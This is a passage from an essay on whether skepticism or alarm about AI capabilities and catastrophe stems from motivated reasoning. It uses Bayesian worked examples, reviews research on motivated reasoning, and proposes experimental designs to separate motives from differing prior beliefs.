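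In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, the journalist Jesse Singal suspects that Bender and her coauthor Alex Hanna let moral outrage about AI affect their view of how useful it is, a motive unrelated to human uniqueness. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) discusses a working paper on the same subject, the moralization of AI. If people find it hard to admit that something they consider wrong also works well, they may underrate AI even if they don't mind that it resembles them. Osita Nwanevu, replying to Singal, gave a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on a motive. He argued that whether a system can really think affects whether it can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors, and therefore how many jobs it can replace.

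### What a motive can show

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, objected to Rosenberg's reasoning in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026). He wrote that denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, whereas denial is a psychological response to discomfort. He accused Rosenberg of shifting from one to the other and of "poisoning the well", or prejudicing an audience against people before they have spoken.

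Mind Matters, which published Stevens's article, mentions "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism" in its appeal for donations, so it has a clear stake in human distinctiveness. But Stevens is right about the difference between denial and denialism, whatever his motive for writing. Rejecting his argument because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false.

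The origin of a belief can still matter because it affects how much we learn from someone holding it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a program can translate contracts reliably, and then a translator tells us it can't. If she is impartial, she might say this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Our probability that she is right should then rise to 82%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82. If she badly wants the program to fail, she might say it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, so her opinion should raise our probability only to 51%.

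If we discover that a belief came from a process that would have produced it whatever the facts were, we should stop counting it as evidence, but we shouldn't adopt the opposite belief. After learning about the translator's motive, we are back to knowing almost nothing about the program. Similarly, if researchers proved that someone had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% purely to protect human uniqueness, that wouldn't make 10% or 30% any more likely to be right.

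This applies only to what we take on trust. If the translator also shows us a contract in which the program turned "may" into "must", we can read both versions ourselves, and her motive for finding the error doesn't matter. Many people in this dispute give arguments that others can check, so their motives matter less than the essays about denial suggest.

### Two honest people and one test

It is often impossible to detect a motive from how someone reacts to evidence. Suppose a teacher and a lawyer each give a 10% chance that a new system can reason about all sorts of unfamiliar problems, and then the system passes a test. Both think a system with this ability would pass 90% of the time. But the teacher thinks a system without it would still pass 60% of the time by using shortcuts, and the lawyer thinks it would pass only 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability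 after new evidence, gives

teacher: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

lawyer: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The lawyer and the teacher began with the same opinion and saw the same result, but the lawyer is now more than three times as confident as the teacher. Both followed the rule exactly and disagree only about how easy the test is to pass without the ability, though the lawyer might well think the teacher is in denial. The teacher could have learned to expect shortcuts from earlier language tests that contained accidental cues.

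Researchers could investigate that disagreement by giving the test to simple programs that certainly can't reason, such as one that picks answers by counting words, and seeing how many pass. If only a few did, the teacher would have to lower her 60% or explain why more sophisticated shortcuts should work so much better. If she kept it at 60% without a reason, that would be a better sign of a motive than her original 14%.

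It can be rational to become suspicious of a test only after seeing the result. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that the answers to a test have leaked, and that any system would pass a leaked test 90% of the time. On a sound test, a system with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. One person starts out 10% confident that the system has the ability, and the other starts at 90%. After the system passes, the doubter should raise her probability of a leak from 20% to about 56%, while the believer should raise his only to about 22%. The doubter is reasoning like an adult who steps on a bathroom scale, reads 20 kilograms and concludes that the scale is broken, though she may seem to be inventing excuses.

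### The trouble with studies of motivated reasoning

Political scientists have argued for years about whether voters reject unwelcome conclusions to protect their identity or because of evidence. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes two common kinds of experiment. In one, participants read about the same research method but are told that it reached either a conclusion their party likes or one it dislikes. If they rate the method lower after the unwelcome conclusion, the experimenter attributes this to a political motive. But people who honestly think the conclusion is false have a reason to suspect the method, just as someone who thinks a test leaked has a reason to doubt a machine's score on it.

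The other kind of experiment attributes identical information to either a friendly or a hostile source. The source affects both people's political motives and how reliable they expect the information to be, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed their answers. The experiments that label a poem as human or AI work have the same weakness.

Druckman and McGrath (2019) made a similar criticism of research on opinions about climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*. They argued that many results attributed to motivated reasoning would also appear if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which evidence was credible.

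Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, modelled people who want both to be accurate and to reach a favoured conclusion. In this simple model, for every motivated person there is a possible unmotivated person who starts with different beliefs but agrees with them after any piece of evidence. Suppose a woman would put the odds that a system can reason at 1 to 9 if she cared only about accuracy, but she hates the idea and halves them to 1 to 18. A man with no feelings about it puts the odds at 1 to 18 because of what he has read. Both then see a result that is nine times as likely if the system can reason as if it can't, so they multiply their odds by nine and arrive at 9 to 18, or 33%. They will go on agreeing after every later result, so watching how they respond to evidence can't reveal which of them has the motive.

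These criticisms show that many experiments can't detect motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. Some better evidence suggests that people are less biased than is commonly thought. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* found that earlier research doesn't justify claims that partisan bias in reasoning is inevitable, and that evidence has less effect in hostile settings. If this is also true of debates about AI, calling people denialists may make them less willing to accept evidence about it.

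Clever doubters may just be better at making excuses, a possibility that *Bayesian or biased?* tested in politics. It compared people's revised beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. Participants who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to that standard, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse. This is somewhat reassuring about the intellectuals whom Turing suspected, but the participants were judging political claims, and their pride in thinking wasn't under threat.

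### Cows, sheep and lunch

Research on eating meat shows how an experimenter can get around these problems. Many people like meat but don't like to harm animals that can think and feel. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) predicted that people would relieve this conflict by deciding that the animals they eat have less of a mind.

Their first study found only that people attributed less mind to animals they considered suitable for eating. This could be because people prefer to eat animals that actually have simpler minds. In the second study, meat eaters rated a cow and a sheep after being told that one would go on living in a field and the other would go to a slaughterhouse. They attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter, although a farmer's plans for a sheep are not evidence of its intelligence.

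In the third study, everyone wrote about how animals become meat, but some expected to taste meat afterwards and others expected fruit. Those who expected meat denied more of the animals' mental capacities, and this denial was associated with less unpleasant feeling. Prior beliefs about cows can't explain the result, because the experimenters decided at random who would expect meat, so the two groups should have started with the same beliefs on average. Expecting to eat beef also gave participants no evidence about cows' minds.

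Like the experiment with robots in radioactive mines, this makes it plausible that people sometimes deny a mind to avoid guilt, but nobody's sense of being special was at stake. Minds are also unusually easy to deny because nobody can check them. Participants weren't asked whether a cow could find its way back to a barn. That can be tested, so it is closer to asking whether a program can find a fault in some software.

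### Raising the threat and nothing else

A similar test of capability discounting must change how threatened people feel without telling them anything new about machines. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says most scholars now agree that experimenters must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly in politics. This is especially hard with AI, because the obvious way to make people feel that machines are encroaching on human abilities is to tell them what machines can do.

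One solution is to threaten human uniqueness with something other than AI. Half the participants could read that crows make tools, whales have dialects and chimpanzees plan ahead, while the other half read equally surprising facts about volcanoes. Everyone would then see the same record of a program's successes and failures, and estimate how it would do on the next ten tasks. If reading about animals lowered the estimates, prior beliefs about AI couldn't be the reason. If the estimates didn't differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because people may not feel threatened by what animals can do, or may respond by discounting the animals' abilities. The experimenters would therefore have to ask participants whether the text had made humans seem less special.

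Another solution is to change the order of the information. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) relies on the fact that a Bayesian who receives the same information in a different order should end up with the same belief. A motive can make the order matter, because it can only affect how people read information they receive after they acquire the motive.

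In their first study, Americans considered real ballot propositions and learned which party's supporters tended to favour them, either before or after reading reasons for or against. An endorsement from a participant's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason. Many psychologists would have taken this as a sign of bias, but people may simply have treated their party's opinion as useful information. If the endorsement had made them read the reasons selectively, it should have had more effect when it came first, and it did not.

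In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. When participants knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. So having a side to defend apparently changed how they took in the information, whereas belonging to a party had not.

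The same design would work for AI. One group would read a text claiming that AI is making humans less special, then a record of what a particular system had done. A second group would read them in the reverse order. Both groups would have the same information about machines, so if the first group gave lower estimates of the system's ability, the content of the text couldn't explain the difference. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, so reading order alone could affect the estimates. To check for this, other participants would read a neutral text, first or last, in place of the threatening one.

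The order effect in Little and Nunnari's second study also suggests where to look for capability discounting. They speculated that politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, surveys of the public could find almost no discounting even if it were common among people who write about AI for a living.

Any of these experiments would need more participants to detect an effect on catastrophe estimates than to detect one on ability estimates. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations four times out of five. That is about 180 people per group for the effect of 0.3 on ability assumed earlier, and nearly 2,000 for the resulting effect of 0.09 on catastrophe estimates.

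### Reassurance, money and advance promises

Experimenters could also try to relieve the threat instead of raising it. Before looking at a system's record, some participants would write about a human quality they value, such as loyalty to friends, while others would write about their furniture. If people had been marking the machine down to feel better about being human, those who wrote about a human quality would have less need to do so and should give higher estimates. If their doubts came from the record, the exercise should make no difference. In Cha and Baek's companion experiment, affirmation helped threatened people with intellectual tasks, which suggests that such an exercise might work. But it might also put people in a generous mood, which researchers could check by asking for a few estimates about something unthreatening, such as the price of hydrogen.

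Paying people for accurate answers can discourage them from saying things they don't believe, as they sometimes do in surveys. A novelist may tell a survey in protest that AI can't write dialogue, then predict quite accurately how readers will rate its dialogue if she can win $100 for being right. Payment is less useful against sincere bias. When Little and Nunnari paid participants for correctly predicting how others would vote, being assigned to argue a side still affected their predictions, though less than it affected their own voting intentions. Payment also can't help with predictions of human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money if they came true.

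*The Fake News Effect* (2020), by the economist Michael Thaler, describes a way to test for motives even when people start with different beliefs. Thaler asked people for a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told either that the right answer was higher or that it was lower, and judged whether the message came from a truthful or a false source. By their own account, the two messages were equally likely to be true, so they had no reason to trust one more than the other. They still tended to trust messages that favoured what they wanted to believe.

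For AI, participants could guess a model's score on a new test, choosing a number they think the score is equally likely to be above or below. Someone who guessed 40% would then read either that the score was above 40% or that it was below. If she regularly trusts the "below" messages more, she probably wants the machine to do badly, whether her guess was 5% or 80%. This method comes closest to solving the problem of the teacher and the lawyer, because it corrects for each person's starting point. However, people who choose their number carelessly could look biased when they aren't. The method also can't identify the motive, which might be fear for a job or anger about copyright, though combining it with a randomly assigned threat to human uniqueness would help.

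Researchers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds. In the long collaboration between AI skeptics and worried experts, participants were asked what would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. For *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) described extraordinary events to voters, such as one party causing an economic collapse. When the events favoured the other party, 12% of partisans imagined switching to it, although ordinary campaign messages barely affect party loyalty. So people who don't respond to the evidence they usually see may still respond to more dramatic evidence.

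An advance answer is most informative if the event then happens. Suppose a doubter says in January that she would raise her estimate from 10% to 40% if a model ran a small shop at a profit for six months. In July a model does it, and she moves to 12%. She may have a good reason, such as learning that the owner's brother was secretly setting the prices. But if she has learned only that the model succeeded, she has broken her own rule, which is more informative than if she had disagreed with someone else's.

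Little and Nunnari mention research by Lilley and Wheaton that compared how people respond to information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable. The explanation is that a hypothetical gives people less reason to defend themselves. An experimenter could tell half the participants that a model had solved 97% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and ask the other half to suppose that it had. If the first group rated the model's ability lower, that would suggest defensiveness, though they might also be less certain of a result they were told about than one they were asked to assume.

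Participants may not care enough about AI for any of these tests to provoke a defence. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist, raises a similar worry about earlier experiments, in which people's beliefs often moved with the evidence. It describes starting from what each participant cares about, and using GPT-3 to make it practical to tailor arguments to each person. Researchers studying AI could ask participants which human ability matters most to them, then show them evidence of how well AI performs at it, such as results on poetry for a poet or on proofs for a mathematician. Because the people who care most about an ability would also know the most about it, researchers would still have to vary the threat at random.

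### Motives for a high estimate

People who expect catastrophe may have motives too, and their critics most often suggest commercial ones. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when people in the industry warn about extinction, they are also advertising how important their work is, because a technology that could destroy everyone must deserve enormous investment. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to stop people from freely distributing open-source competitors.

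A financial motive would explain claims about AI's ability better than claims about its danger. Someone selling AI would want a high P(capable) and a low P(harmful | capable) in the formula for catastrophe estimates, since customers want a powerful product that does what they ask. Warnings of extinction also invite regulation. A large company might welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals more, but then its public statements would be strategic, and its employees could privately believe something different. Anonymous surveys would help separate these possibilities, as would comparing people who own shares in AI companies with equally informed people who don't.

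Some of the best-known warnings came from people who had left AI companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. People who leave a company to criticize it are unlikely to be marketing it. The article responds that the industry has cultivated a myth about brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. This may be true, but if staying at a company shows greed and leaving shows sincere belief in the myth, no behaviour could show that someone had become worried because of the evidence.

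*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) examines what the AI industry's claims accomplish, setting aside whether they are accurate. Green thinks they mainly concentrate power and resources in AI companies. He may be right, but a claim can benefit the people who make it and still be true, so his argument gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate of what AI can do or how dangerous it is.

Concern about status could raise or lower someone's estimate of what AI can do. One argument in the collection by Koçak and colleagues is that prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around them, so a smarter AI threatens their status and identity. This could explain equally well why one eminent scientist is terrified of AI and why another insists that it is stupid. Because the argument fits both reactions, it gives no reason to expect one over the other, unless someone finds out beforehand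 which scientists will react in which way.

Group loyalty is probably easier to study. A high estimate of the chance of catastrophe makes a person look serious in some circles and gullible in others. Researchers could ask people for their estimates twice, once in private and once where colleagues would see the answer, in random order. If people who worry about AI gave 20% in public and 8% in private, and skeptics gave 0.1% in public and 1% in private, both groups would be adjusting their answers to suit their colleagues. Matching public and private answers wouldn't rule out loyalty, because people can sincerely come to believe what their friends believe.

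A high estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe might also express general pessimism. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) interprets stories of an AI apocalypse as signs of a deeper fear about mortality and where civilization is heading, but it doesn't measure anyone's fear. Researchers could start by asking the same people about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. If someone's estimates were all several times higher than average, pessimism would be a possible cause, but so would a well-founded belief that governments handle emergencies badly. Asteroids are the most useful of the three because nobody's competence affects how many are on course to hit Earth. An experimenter could separate mood from reasoning more cleanly by showing some participants a depressing film about something unrelated, then giving everyone the same information about AI and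 asking for a catastrophe estimate.

Enthusiasm can distort judgments of ability as well. Cun and colleagues found that readers who thought AI couldn't think tended to overrate the reasoning in human writing, while readers who thought it could tended to overrate AI's reasoning and look harder for flaws in the human text. These readers differed in what they believed, which may not have reflected what they wished were true. Thaler's method could test whether wishes also distort judgment. If they do, a person who wants AI to be powerful, or who has spent years warning that it will be, would trust a message that a model did better than she guessed more than a message that it did worse.

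Little and Nunnari's second study could be repeated almost unchanged with AI catastrophe as the topic. Participants would all read the same evidence about AI and be randomly assigned to argue that a disaster is likely or unlikely. Only some would know their side before reading. If knowing it early pushed the two sides further apart, the result would apply to both Rosenberg and Bender, and to anyone else who knows what they will have to write about each new test result before they read it.
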